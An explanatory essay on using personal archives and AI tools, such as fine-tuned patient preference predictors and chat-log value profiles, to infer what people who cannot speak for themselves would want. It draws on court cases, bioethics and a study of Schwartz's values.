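# Using personal data archives to represent a person's values after death, incapacity or change

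## What it means to represent a person who cannot speak for themselves

A personal archive is the set of records a person leaves, on purpose or not, including letters, diaries, emails, messages, photographs, recordings, purchases, device logs and, more recently, conversations with chatbots. Representing someone from an archive means using those records to work out what they would choose, or what mattered to them, when they cannot say so themselves. Families have long done this by reading the records themselves. AI systems can now read thousands of messages and reply in a particular person's manner. Medical ethicists have proposed using them to predict what unconscious patients would want, and *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) notes that other systems already simulate the dead from their data. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) reports that when a key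 treatment decision has to be made, between a quarter and a third of hospitalized adults lack the capacity to make it, and many patients have left no instructions.

### A feeding tube and an archive of email

Suppose a woman of seventy has a severe brain haemorrhage. Months later she cannot speak, swallow safely or recognize anyone, and her doctors expect no improvement. A feeding tube could keep her alive for several years. She left no instructions. Her son believes she would want to be kept alive, but her daughter believes she would hate it. They have her laptop, which holds twenty years of email.

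Mr Justice Hayden (2017) heard a case very like this one in the Court of Protection, which makes decisions for adults in England and Wales who lack mental capacity. It concerned "Mrs P", a 72-year-old woman in a minimally conscious state. The hospital trust wanted to continue feeding her, through a tube in the wall of her abdomen. Her daughter, Q, objected that Mrs P had often said she would not want medical treatment to prolong her life. Q was sure her mother must have put this in writing, so she searched three years of undeleted emails and found one from May 2013. After some domestic chat, Mrs P had mentioned a television programme on dementia, called her own father's last years "a travesty of life", and added, "Get the pillow ready if I get that way!"

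The barristers for the hospital and for Mrs P both suggested that this might be a throwaway remark, like "take me out and shoot me". Hayden took it more seriously, mostly because of its context and the other evidence. The programme had reminded Mrs P of a decline that still distressed her. She hid her illnesses from her family. A neighbour with lung disease remembered the two of them agreeing that they would not want to linger. Her daughters had told the doctors about her wishes within days of her collapse, before anyone asked. Hayden also gave weight to Q's search, because she would hardly have gone through years of mail for a view her mother had never expressed. He refused the hospital's application. Software able to find the pillow sentence in a second could not have supplied the corroboration that made it persuasive.

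### Dead, incapacitated, or alive but changed

Mrs P was incapacitated and had no present view that could conflict with her earlier one. She had pulled out the tube in her nose about fifty times, and the lawyers explored whether this was a kind of refusal. The medical experts told the court that she was responding to irritation and could no longer form a wish about treatment. The only wishes anyone could consult were her past ones, but the decision would affect her while she was still alive.

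If she had died, there would be no treatment to decide on, but her family might still have to decide what happens to her papers, or whether to let someone build a griefbot, a chatbot or avatar that imitates a particular dead person. A dead person cannot suffer from such a choice, but also has no way to correct it, even by grimacing.

Now suppose instead that the woman has dementia and is cheerful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes a patient who identified deeply with her intellect and, while competent, did not want her life prolonged if she developed dementia. Once she has dementia, she no longer cares about her intellect, but she likes gardening and music and may still be attached to the people around her. Her archive would describe priorities she no longer has. Even without illness, anyone who has lost a faith or left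 a political party since their twenties has an archive that records values they no longer hold, though a competent person can object to being represented by them. People have long disputed whether earlier wishes should govern how the later person is treated.

One person can pass through all three situations in turn, and an email that is good evidence in one can be poor evidence in the next. The line "Get the pillow ready" applies better to a woman with no awareness than to a contented one, even though a programme about dementia prompted it.

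### Who decides, and by what standard

When a patient cannot make a decision, a person called a surrogate, usually a relative, makes it for them. An advance directive is a document in which a person states, while still competent, how they want to be treated if they lose capacity. It may name a surrogate, give instructions such as refusing life support in a permanent vegetative state, or do both.

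When no directive settles the matter, the usual standard in medical ethics is substituted judgment: the surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) gives the example of a surrogate who must decide whether a comatose patient should start dialysis. Under this standard, the surrogate's own opinion of dialysis should not affect the decision. If nobody knows enough about the patient to judge what they would have chosen, the surrogate relies on the patient's best interests instead, which in practice often means what a reasonable person would want.

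Under English law, a valid advance refusal that covers the situation binds the doctors. Otherwise, the test is the patient's best interests, and their likely choice is one consideration. But according to the British Medical Association/Royal College of Physicians' *practical guidance for best interests decision-making*, when it is clear what the patient would have decided about life-sustaining treatment, that almost always determines what is in their best interests.

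A directive also differs from an archive because signing one is a decision, like signing a will. Funer and Hempeler take up an argument by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock that a directive is "performative, not merely evidentiary". Someone who jokes about a pillow has revealed an attitude but has not made a decision. The hospital's barrister pressed a version of this point, arguing that a forceful, educated woman who had watched her father and husband decline would have made a formal refusal if she had really meant it. Hayden replied with the story, perhaps apocryphal, of a leading authority on wills who died without one. Busy people put such things off, so the lack of a directive is weak evidence that no wish existed. But without a directive, whoever reads the emails is reconstructing a decision that the patient never made.

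### What a system might report

The woman's twenty years of email might yield three different answers, and the sentence "she would not want the tube" could express any of them.

The simplest is a recorded statement, which gives her exact words, the date and the person she was addressing. Anyone with access to the archive can check it.

A more ambitious answer is to say what she would have said if asked about the present situation when she was last competent. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) aim to recover the preferences and values the patient held when last autonomous. Few people write emails about feeding tubes, so this approach has to go beyond the record.

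Last, a system might try to report what she would have come to want after living with her condition. People facing an illness revise their ideas of what they can bear. In a 2013 Supreme Court judgment quoted in the British Medical Association/Royal College of Physicians guidance, Lady Hale said that even if a court can establish a patient's past views, they might have changed under the strain of his current predicament.

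Substituted judgment does not clearly favour either the last competent answer or the later view. Moore, Blumenthal-Barby and Nelson (2025), in *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths*, write that most clinical ethicists have asked themselves, "What would they say, if we could talk to them right now?" The person imagined here could be the woman as she was on the morning of her haemorrhage, shown her own medical chart, or a woman who has been through the ten months since. The two might disagree, and a relative with a strong sense of "what Mum would say" may not know which woman they are imagining.

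The answers also differ in how far anyone can test them. Researchers can approximate the last competent answer by asking healthy people about imaginary illnesses and checking whether a relative or a program predicts their replies (relatives get about a third of them wrong). No check is possible with the actual patient, as Earp and colleagues concede. She cannot confirm the answer now, and even if she recovers, the illness may have changed her so much that she answers differently than she would have before. Recovered patients are therefore unreliable sources on their earlier views. They are probably better sources on the later view, but only for conditions from which people recover.

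### Preferences and values

A preference is what a person would choose among options, such as having a tube or not, or being in hospital or at home. A value is a lasting priority, such as independence or family, that guides many choices. The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which governs decisions for people who lack capacity in England and Wales, lists the two kinds of evidence separately. A decision-maker must consider the person's past and present wishes and feelings, especially any written statement, and also the beliefs and values that would be likely to influence the person's decision.

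Archives hold many preferences, mostly about everyday matters such as restaurants and train times. Values matter because they also apply to situations the person never considered. In *Briggs v Briggs*, a 2016 case that the British Medical Association/Royal College of Physicians guidance quotes at length, there was no evidence that Mr Briggs had ever thought about the best outcome his doctors could offer him. Mr Justice Charles reasoned from Mr Briggs's views on how life should be lived and concluded that he would have found life in that condition intolerable. In another case from the same guidance, a man's belief that life was sacred and only God could take it away pointed strongly towards continued treatment.

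Values apply to many situations, but they rarely determine a single choice. Mrs P prized her independence and also loved the company of the people closest to her. A list of her values would include both without showing which should govern the decision about a feeding tube. Hayden could rank them because he had heard how she behaved when her health was at stake. She took her tablets in the bedroom, out of sight, and went to hospital without telling her daughters.

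Some preferences are about how a treatment decision is made rather than the treatment itself. A patient may care less about whether she is given a tube than about who decides, and may want her husband to choose even if he chooses wrongly. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, argue that a predictor should estimate these preferences too, and how strongly the patient holds them.

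### Language models, fine-tuning and retrieval

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to continue a passage plausibly, which also lets it answer questions. If it has no information about a private individual, its answers about that person can only be guesses based on what people in general, or similar people, tend to want. Statisticians would call that starting guess a population prior.

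Fine-tuning is a second, smaller round of training on a chosen set of texts, in this case one person's records. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of training a general model further on a large collection of radiological images. The model keeps its general abilities, but its answers shift towards the patterns in the new material.

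Retrieval uses software to search the archive for passages relevant to the question, without changing the model. The software then either shows the passages to the reader or gives them to the model to use in its answer.

In 2024, Earp and colleagues proposed a personalized patient preference predictor, or P4. It would be a language model fine-tuned, or trained further, on a patient's emails, posts, health records and questionnaire answers, with extra passes over the medically relevant material. They describe the result as a "digital psychological twin", meaning a model set up to answer as one particular person would. As of April 2026 they had not finished a detailed prototype, though another group had tested a similar system built with somewhat different methods.

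### Evidence for a decision, or a stand-in that decides

In Mrs P's case, the email was evidence that barristers attacked, relatives explained, and a judge weighed. A digital twin's answers could be used in the same way, as further evidence that the family may disbelieve, or they could be treated as the person's own decisions.

Several steps lie between these roles. In 2007, Shalowitz and colleagues discussed a tool that would predict a patient's wishes from the preferences of similar people. They suggested that it might inform or replace the surrogate, or that people might choose between these options in their own directives. The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler later described intermediate arrangements. Under a "weak default", doctors would follow the prediction unless the surrogate objected. Under a "strong default", they would follow it unless there were compelling reasons to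 think it contradicted the patient's values. Funer and Hempeler also cite a proposal to give the decision to an algorithm, rather than to relatives, when the patient has no legally authorized surrogate.

One argument for using a model instead of a relative to represent a patient is that relatives can mistake their own views for the patient's. In a 2017 case, Mr Justice Hayden declined to rely on a daughter's account of what her father wanted, partly because she said his wishes were indistinguishable from her own. A model has no grief or inheritance to sway it, but it also has no information about the patient beyond its data. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) describes this as a change from "relational empathy to probabilistic inference", and warns that models trained on unbalanced data may reproduce existing disparities in care.

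Systems also do not always stay in the role their designers gave them. *Cognitive Digital Twins* describes an imagined worker, Maya, whose AI twin answers clients quickly. Eventually her colleagues begin to treat the twin as Maya for routine purposes, though nobody has decided to transfer her authority to it. Unlike the woman with the feeding tube, Maya can overrule her twin.

### The conditions an archive must meet

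*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into a counterfactual question, about what the patient would have decided, and a normative claim, that the right course is to do it. An archive has to help with the question without anyone assuming the claim. For it to represent someone, five things must hold:

1. The record contains the evidence. Q found one telling paragraph in three years of mail, and only because she had not deleted it.
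2. The inference from the record to the answer is sound. Someone has to get from a joke about a pillow to a view about tube feeding without inventing the steps.
3. The accuracy is adequate for the use. An error rate that is harmless when a family chooses funeral music may be unacceptable when it decides whether a patient lives.
4. The earlier wishes still have authority. They may lack it if the patient has become someone with different concerns, or if the person is dead and the living have stronger claims.
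5. The person agreed. Q searched messages that her mother had sent to her. The family with the laptop would be reading everything their mother wrote to anyone, and training a model on it goes further still.

Strength in one of these conditions does not make up for weakness in another. Better software may improve the inference and the accuracy, but it cannot recover a conversation that nobody recorded, and even a flawless prediction is no substitute for the person's permission. A human decision-maker who treats the archive as evidence can notice that one condition is weak and turn to other sources, as Hayden did when he heard from the neighbour and the sisters. When a stand-in replaces the decision-maker, nobody makes that check, so all five conditions have to hold before it answers.

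## What personal archives contain and what they leave out

Q could find her mother's remark about the pillow because Mrs P had put it in an email. If Mrs P had telephoned instead, the only trace might have been a line in a call log. Devices now record people's actions in great detail but capture much less about their reasons, and people can do the same thing for opposite reasons.

### Lifelogs

A lifelog is a continuous, largely automatic record of what a person does, sees, hears or says. In 1945 the American engineer Vannevar Bush imagined a forerunner, the Memex, a desk that would store all of its owner's books, records and letters. In *MyLifeBits*, Gemmell, Bell and Lueder (2006) describe the best-known attempt to build a lifelog. From 2001 these three Microsoft researchers collected everything they could about Gordon Bell's life. They started with his papers and photographs, then added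 the web pages he visited, his phone calls and a log of his keystrokes. SenseCam, a wearable camera, took one to two thousand photographs a day.

By November 2005 the store held 245,371 items and filled about 108 gigabytes, more than half of it video. Bell's 97,271 emails made up two-fifths of the items but only 0.3 gigabytes, less than a three-hundredth of the data. Evidence of the kind Q found would mostly be in those emails.

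Lifelogs are good evidence of a person's habits, including how they spent their time, which is some guide to their priorities. Gemmell and his co-authors suggest that a log of keyboard and mouse activity can show how much a document mattered by recording how much its owner used it. But they admit that they often opened web pages just so that the system would keep a copy, and they expect their "progeny will wonder why we were there". A grandchild who judged their interests by counting page visits would credit them with some they never had.

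Bell later wrote that the project stopped in 2007, when Microsoft's plans no longer included the database it needed. He eventually gave up logging his life, and MIT Technology Review's *life logging is dead long live life logging* quotes him as saying that it wasn't "bringing a lot of value to my life". The same article points out that most people now record more and more about themselves without thinking about it, even if only in their email. In *Lifelogging is dead (for now)*, Elgan predicted that deliberate lifelogging would return once AI took over managing the data.

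*Don't write for LLMs, just record everything* (RobertM, 2026) describes a prototype at Lightcone, which runs the web forum LessWrong. The post covers logging keystrokes, taking frequent screenshots, and recording and transcribing conversations with each speaker labelled. Continuous screen video may still cost too much to store in searchable form, but RobertM thinks an ordinary software subscription could cover nearly everything else. The aim is to help people at work, for example by recovering the details of a talk with a colleague. For anyone studying values, the transcripts are the main advance on Bell's system of step counts and snapshots, because people often give their reasons in conversation.

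### Diaries, public writing, messages and chatbot logs

When the Morgan Library in New York invited Bell to speak at an exhibition on diaries, he wondered how a diary differs from MyLifeBits: "Is it just the explicit act of reflection? Purpose?" Reflection is the important difference for representing a person's values, because it shows how they judged their own actions. A location log might show that a man stayed at home on Sunday. In his diary, he might add that he had meant to visit his sister and was ashamed that he hadn't. But diarists leave out what they take for granted, and someone who writes only when unhappy will leave a misleadingly unhappy record.

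Public writing often gives reasons at length, and its author has usually thought about them. But it is written for an audience, which can distort how the author comes across. *You Should Write More Online*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, ends with a passage from Jorge Luis Borges, whose narrator complains that the famous "Borges" has a "perverse custom of falsifying and magnifying things". Public writing can also leave out much of a person's life, since someone can publish a million words on statistics without mentioning any relatives. *Writing For The AIs*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that many people share a style and a set of opinions but are quite different individuals, so published opinions may identify someone's intellectual circle better than they identify the person.

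Messages contain favours, apologies and cancelled plans, so they can reveal what someone gave up for whom. Someone who repeatedly moves work meetings to drive a friend to hospital has shown a priority without ever stating it. Messages also depend on shared context. A sister would understand "Not like Dad, please", but the phrase would be nearly useless to a stranger. People also adjust what they express to whoever they are addressing. Much of any correspondence is written by other people.

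Chatbot logs may include things a person would tell no one else, such as questions about a diagnosis or drafts of a difficult letter. They are also easy to misread. The user may have been asking on a friend's behalf, trying out an opinion, or replying "yes, exactly" to a sentence the chatbot wrote.

A full log contains much more than the "memory" that a chatbot keeps about its user. Gwern (2026), in *Guardian Angels*, describes these memory features as typically short notes of simple facts, such as "lives in San Francisco", and complains that most chatbots never ask their users anything. He is not a neutral judge, because he has founded a company to build an alternative. But a family that inherited only the notes might learn what city their mother lived in and nothing about what she discussed with the chatbot. Gwern adds that a lifetime of records is too long for a model's context window,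 the amount of text it can take in at once. A person or program therefore has to choose what the model reads.

### Mindfiles

A researcher can ask people about their values directly instead of inferring them from records. The sociologist William Sims Bainbridge (2006) describes a set of questionnaires he has used for "personality capture", with 22,000 items, each requiring two answers. One module, The Year 2100, came from an online survey in which about 20,000 people predicted how the world would change over the next century. Bainbridge condensed their replies into 2,000 predictions. A person completing the module rates how good and how likely each prediction is.

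Asking people to rate both how good and how likely something is separates what they want from what they expect. Someone who does nothing to bring about world peace may not care about it or may think it hopeless, and the two ratings distinguish these cases. Bainbridge uses them to construct each person's "utopia", the things they rate as very good but unlikely.

Terasem, a movement that the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt co-founded, calls a collection of data about a person a mindfile. Its adherents hope that future software could turn a detailed enough mindfile into a conscious copy of the person. Terasem's website LifeNaut accepts uploaded files, journal entries and questionnaire answers.

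Questionnaires can distort the answers they collect. In Terasem's *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* (2024), Matthew Stevenson and Bainbridge explain why they redesigned theirs. The old version combined two questions in an eight-by-eight grid for each item, giving 64 possible answers and no neutral point. Responses clustered in the four corners, which Stevenson and Bainbridge attribute to decision fatigue. The new version asks the two questions separately, on nine-point scales that include zero. The older mindfiles therefore show people with strong views on almost everything, partly because of the form.

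### The argument for recording oneself

Robert Ettinger, who launched the cryonics movement in the 1960s, proposed freezing the dead in the hope that later medicine could revive them. He suggested that ordinary written records, photographs and tapes might help future technicians fill in damaged parts of a frozen brain. Turchin's *Digital Immortality* describes an approach that does not rely on a preserved brain. It defines digital immortality as collecting information about a person in the expectation that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, will use it to resurrect them.

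*What are articles on "lifelogging as life extension"?* (Mati_Roy, 2020) lists writings on the idea that recording a life can help extend it. The argument assumes that what matters in survival is the continuation of memories, personality and values. People can lose these gradually, as they do in dementia, so survival is a matter of degree and each extra recording preserves a little more of the person. Many philosophers would reject that assumption and say that even a perfect copy is someone else. Their objection matters less if the records are kept for a more modest reason, that other people may one day need to know what the person valued.

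Gwern argues for writing online more as a way to influence large language models than as a way to survive. He says that people who stop writing online are erasing their "facts, values, preferences, goals, identity" from the future, by which he means from these models. Companies train the models on public text, so anyone who publishes can nudge them. As evidence, he reports that current models sometimes adopt a "Gwern" mentor persona, which the AI researcher Janus traces to Gwern's early writing about GPT-3.

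RobertM doubts that public writing will preserve either people or their values. As a route to resurrection, it matters only for people who die without having their brains preserved before a well-intentioned superintelligence arrives. If such a system arrives sooner, people will stop dying involuntarily, and if a hostile one arrives, it is unlikely to resurrect anybody. RobertM also argues that a small influence on a powerful system would not secure a proportionate share of a good future. In an example with invented numbers, a person's writing supplies one of the 10,000 bits that make up the system's preferences. Because values are complex, that bit would not make the future even close to 0.01 per cent as good as the person could wish. One commenter replied that the same is true of having children or a statue, and that people want to leave a mark anyway.

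A family that wants to know what a woman valued needs her records, which she could have kept private until then, even if she never influenced every future model. RobertM makes the related point that someone can write down the information a model needs and give it to one that is already trained. Private records are more useful than public writing for this purpose because they can include subjects people never publish.

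*Microsoft's Kin Phones Resurrect the Lifelogging Debate* (Xconomy, 2010) reports that Abigail Sellen and Steve Whittaker, who study how people use technology, criticised the idea of recording everything. They listed five things a lifelog might help its owner do, including finding lost objects, reminiscing and noticing patterns in their own behaviour, and found little evidence that existing systems helped with any of them. A later paper by Whittaker, Kalnikaite and colleagues, *Socio-technical lifelogging*, describes the uptake of such systems as generally disappointing.

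Bell's team argued that nobody can predict which old bill or business card they will need, so the safest course is to keep them all. Sellen and Whittaker replied that no system can capture everything, and that a vast store can bury the valuable parts. Software that can read the whole archive makes the second problem less serious. But it doesn't address their further point that digital records are cues to memory rather than memories. A photograph of a lunch might remind Bell of a quarrel, but after his death other viewers would see only people eating. Gemmell and colleagues similarly observe that future viewers would find an annotated diary of a fishing trip much more valuable than a folder of unlabelled photographs.

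### Why behaviour does not settle values

Suppose a man has not visited his sister for twenty years, though he lives an hour away and has most Sundays free. Now he is unconscious and dying, and the hospital asks whether anyone should call her. A complete lifelog would show every Sunday he spent at home, but he might have stayed there because he did not care about her or because he was afraid she would turn him away. There is little reason to call if he was indifferent, but her visit may be what he most wanted if he was afraid.

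Some invented numbers show how both stories fit. Let a Sunday at home be worth 0. For the indifferent man, seeing his sister is worth 0 and the drive is worth −0.1, so he stays at home. The frightened man values a reconciliation at 1 and being turned away at −0.5. He believes there is a 90 per cent chance that she will turn him away, so he expects a visit to be worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.35, and he stays at home too, even though he cares about his sister a great deal. If the real chance of being turned away is only 10 per cent, the visit would have been worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.85.

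Armstrong and Mindermann prove a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They model a person as two parts. The reward function R represents what the person wants by giving each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner p turns those wants into behaviour, and contains all of the person's rationality, biases and false beliefs. The behaviour π is a rule that gives the person's action in every situation. A pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) = π.

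An observer sees a person's behaviour and wants to infer the reward function behind it. To do so, the observer must also assume a planner, which is a way of turning reward functions into behaviour. But any reward function can be matched to any behaviour, because a planner could produce that behaviour whatever reward function it receives. So anything a person does is compatible with any set of values, if the observer can assume any kind of irrationality.

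Armstrong and Mindermann construct three absurd pairs that fit every possible person. They use a "greedy" planner, p_g, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and its opposite, −p_g, which takes the one with the lowest. They also define a reward function R_π that gives 1 to whatever the person actually does and 0 to everything else. Applied to the brother, the pairs look like this:

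| Pair | What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | Nothing, since every action is worth 0 | He would stay at home whatever he wanted |
| (p_g, R_π) | Staying at home is worth 1 and visiting 0 | He takes the action worth most |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | Staying at home is worth −1 and visiting 0 | He takes the action worth least |

All three rows predict his behaviour perfectly, but in the first he has no values, in the second he has never made a mistake, and in the third he has acted against his own values every Sunday for twenty years.

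Choosing the simplest explanation would probably not lead to a realistic one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Any pair that fits must reproduce the behaviour, so its program cannot be much shorter than a program for the behaviour alone. The absurd pairs need only a few extra lines, so they are among the simplest. A realistic account is probably longer because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects this man, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this step without proving it. Length also does not distinguish a reasonable account from its mirror image, in which both the values and the planner are reversed, because the two are almost equally long.

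More data would not help either, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the brother would do in every situation, which is far more than any archive records. The observer would already know, for example, whether he would get in the car if told that his sister had forgiven him, which in ordinary life one could test by telling him.

The result limits what we can infer about values from behaviour, but not our ability to predict choices. An observer who knew π would know how the man would answer if asked about the phone call. But real archives cover only a small part of a person's behaviour, and seldom the part that matters at a deathbed. To predict from twenty years of Sundays what the man would choose in a new situation, a reader usually has to form some view of what he wanted.

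### Assumptions and statements that narrow the choice

People routinely infer one another's motives and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions. In their example, a poker player, Alice, has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think her hand is better, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, from his confidence, that his hand is better. Watching what she does when she already knows his cards would normally show which she wants, but only if the observer assumes that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

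If we assume only that people mostly do what they want when they understand the situation and little stands in their way, we can rule out the third row of the table for the brother. If we also assume that people rarely prepare for things they have no wish to do, records of preparation become useful too. For example, he may have looked up the route to her house every December. A keystroke log might even contain a letter to her that he typed and then deleted, which an ordinary archive would not have kept.

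His own words would help most. A diary entry reading "I'd go tomorrow if I thought she'd let me in" points strongly to fear. In the formal model, though, writing that sentence is just another action, and a strange enough planner could produce it for any reason. The entry is evidence only if we assume that people usually mean what they write in private. Hayden relied on a similar assumption when he took Mrs P's line about the pillow as an exaggerated expression of a real attitude.

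Some of the assumptions are moral judgements. Treating the man's fear as an obstacle to what he really wanted seems right if he feared embarrassment. If his sister used to hit him, the fear may be a good reason to keep her away, and discounting it would bring her to his bedside against his wishes. Interpreters also differ. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians systematically explained the same behaviour differently, and other work in which the order of the questions changed how people reported their own values. A language model that reads the archive will also bring assumptions that nobody chose for this man, probably absorbed from the people who wrote its training text.

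The most reliable way to narrow the choice is to ask the brother while he can still answer. Gwern proposes that a personal model routinely question its user about preferences instead of passively collecting data. Bainbridge's paired ratings suggest asking the brother how much he would like to see his sister and how he thinks she would receive him.

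## Extracting a profile of values from messages

If nobody asks the brother about his sister while he can still answer, his messages may be the best evidence left. A relative could spend weeks reading them for signs of what he cared about, but a language model can read them much faster and produce a profile, which scores how strongly he expressed each value on a fixed list. Researchers have tested such profiles on living people, who can compare them with their own view of their values.

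### Schwartz's ten values

These researchers use a list of values by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. He surveyed 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries and identified ten basic values, according to *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025). In his theory, everyone shares these ten values but ranks them differently.

Schwartz arranged the values in a circle. Neighbours on the circle, such as stimulation and hedonism, have similar motives, so people who hold one tend to hold the other. Acting on a value often means giving up some of the value on the opposite side. Each row of this table pairs a value with its opposite.

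| Value | Opposite value |
|---|---|
| Self-direction: thinking and acting independently | Security: safety and stability for oneself and society |
| Stimulation: novelty, excitement and challenge | Conformity: holding back from what would upset people or break rules |
| Hedonism: pleasure and enjoyment | Tradition: keeping the customs of one's culture or religion |
| Achievement: success through showing competence | Benevolence: the welfare of people one is close to |
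| Power: status, and control over people and resources | Universalism: the welfare of all people and of nature |

Schwartz (2022) describes the conflicts between power and universalism, and between tradition and hedonism, as nearly universal. But a hard choice can also be between values that are not opposites on the circle, such as Mrs P's independence and her love of company.

People usually score their own values with Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire. The revised version divides the ten values into 19 and has 57 short sentences, three for each value, such as "It is important to her to be humble." Respondents rate how much each sentence describes them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) scored each value by averaging its three ratings and subtracting the respondent's average over all 57. For example, a woman who averages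 5 on tradition scores 0 if her overall average is also 5, but 1.5 if her overall average is 3.5, because tradition then stands out among her priorities.

### From chat logs to a profile

The questionnaire gives one profile for the whole person. For *Value Faces*, Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) built a system that uses people's existing chats to produce a separate profile for each of their relationships.

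The user first exports chat logs from WhatsApp, iMessage or a similar service. Each log contains the user's messages with one other person or one group. The software replaces everyone's name with a label and splits the log wherever two successive messages are more than two hours apart. In early trials, a cut-off below one hour often broke a conversation in half, and one above four hours ran unrelated conversations together. However, the profiles hardly changed when the researchers tried cut-offs from half an hour to twelve hours on three of their own logs.

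A language model then reads each conversation, including the other person's messages for context, and rates the user on the ten values from 1 to 5. A 5 means the user strongly expressed the value, and a 1 means they rejected it or acted against it. If nothing in the conversation relates to a value, the model should answer "no data". Koo and colleagues used Gemma 3 27B, a fairly small model, because they could run it on servers they controlled and avoid sending private messages to a commercial AI service.

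At first, Gemma often gave a value a 1, meaning the person rejected it, when the messages didn't mention it. On the researchers' own chats, 38 per cent of Gemma's ratings were 1s, against 3.4 per cent for a larger model, GPT-5.2. In more than two-thirds of the cases where Gemma gave a 1, GPT-5.2 had found no data. The researchers rewrote the instructions to explain that someone who mocks traditional customs should get a 1 for tradition, but someone who never mentions them should get no rating. The share of 1s fell to 20 per cent, which is still high.

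The model also gives each conversation an insight score from 0 to 100, for how much it reveals about the user's values. Each rating gets a confidence score from 0 to 100, for how much of the text supports it. The system combines the two into a weight, w:

w = [(1 − a) + a × insight/100] × confidence/100

The constant a sets how much the insight score affects a conversation's weight. If a were 0, the score would have no effect. If a were 1, a conversation with an insight score of 0 would have no weight. Koo and colleagues set a at 0.8, so at equal confidence the most revealing conversation has five times the weight of the least revealing one. They chose 0.8 because people in early trials found that the resulting profiles fitted their relationships better than those made with lower settings.

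Suppose the system reads two conversations between a woman and her sister. In one they plan their mother's care, and the model rates the woman's benevolence 5, with insight 90 and confidence 80. In the other she refuses to lend her car, and the model rates it 2, with insight 20 and confidence 50. The weights are:

- planning the care: (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) × 0.8 = 0.736
- refusing the car: (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.18

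Her benevolence score with her sister is (0.736 × 5 + 0.18 × 2) / (0.736 + 0.18), or about 4.4. A plain average would be 3.5. When the system calculates the margin of error, it counts the two conversations as only about one and a half, because one has much more weight than the other.

Weighting ratings by confidence keeps small talk from outweighing the few conversations that reveal a person's values. But the same model supplies both the rating and the confidence, so a confident misreading counts heavily. One participant's log contained threatening, religious language from an in-joke about the film *The Exorcist*. A reader with only the text would have taken it literally.

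### Tests with 18 people

Koo and colleagues tried the system on 18 people, who supplied 79 chat logs containing nearly 6,000 conversations. Most participants were students, and the median age was 19.5.

In one test, the researchers checked whether the profiles differ enough to tell relationships apart. They set aside some conversations, built a profile of each relationship from the rest, and matched each held-out conversation to the profile it most resembled. This identified the right relationship for 36.8 per cent of the conversations, against 23.0 per cent expected by chance. The method beat chance for 16 of the 18 people, so the profiles do differ between relationships, but it still placed nearly two-thirds of the conversations wrongly. The differences may also come from what people were discussing rather than how they felt about each other. One man, for example, scored high on achievement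 with a group of friends who had met to finish video games as fast as possible.

The other test compared the profiles with people's own views. Before seeing any results, participants rated up to ten statements of the form "I show more benevolence toward this friend than toward that one." Excluding neutral answers, they agreed with the system about the direction of the difference 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The statements covered the largest differences the system had found for each person, so it would probably do worse on ordinary ones. Koo and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that people cannot reliably perceive small differences in their own behaviour, so disagreement about those would be hard to interpret. That is a fair reason for the study's design, but a family reading a finished profile would see the small differences too and could easily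 take them seriously.

The ratings also followed Schwartz's circle. Neighbouring values tended to rise and fall together across conversations, with an average correlation of 0.26, while opposite values had an average correlation of −0.17. This suggests that the ratings are not just noise, but it is weaker evidence that they are right, because the model was instructed to act as a specialist in Schwartz's theory and may have reproduced the pattern the theory predicts.

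The model found evidence about self-direction, stimulation and conformity in more than 94 per cent of conversations, but about universalism in only 21 per cent and tradition in only 18 per cent. Tradition includes religious custom, which can determine whether someone would accept life support. A profile based on thousands of conversations might therefore still contain little evidence about the value that matters most to that decision.

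### Different values for different people

One participant uploaded chats from two group projects. He scored higher on power and lower on benevolence in the project he led, and the reverse in the one where he was an ordinary member. He thought this reflected what each project had required of him.

Koo and colleagues call these "demonstrated values", meaning the values a person expresses within a particular relationship, and they treat no profile as more authentic than another. This suits someone who wants to understand how they come across. But a system that represents an absent person has to give one answer, so somebody must decide how to combine the profiles.

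The weighting of conversations can change the result a good deal. Suppose a woman's archive holds 900 conversations with colleagues, in which her benevolence score averages 3, and 100 with her sister, in which it averages 4.5. Her overall score is 3.15 if every conversation counts equally, and 3.75 if the two kinds of relationship count equally. Nothing in her messages shows which method is right. If her employer deletes her work account when she leaves, and the conversations with colleagues are lost, her score becomes 4.5 under either method.

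People also choose what to put in writing and whom to tell. Some people who tried an early version of Value Faces said they had withheld conversations they thought too sensitive to share. One participant texted his friends but called his father about anything important. Because Mrs P hid her illnesses from her family, a profile drawn mainly from her messages to her daughters might have made her seem less concerned with illness than she was.

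One participant thought that the values that stayed steady across her relationships were her own, while those that varied most reflected how she treated different people. That is a sensible starting point, but a value can also look steady because the person hides it from everyone. Another participant said that he cared about achievement far more than his chats showed.

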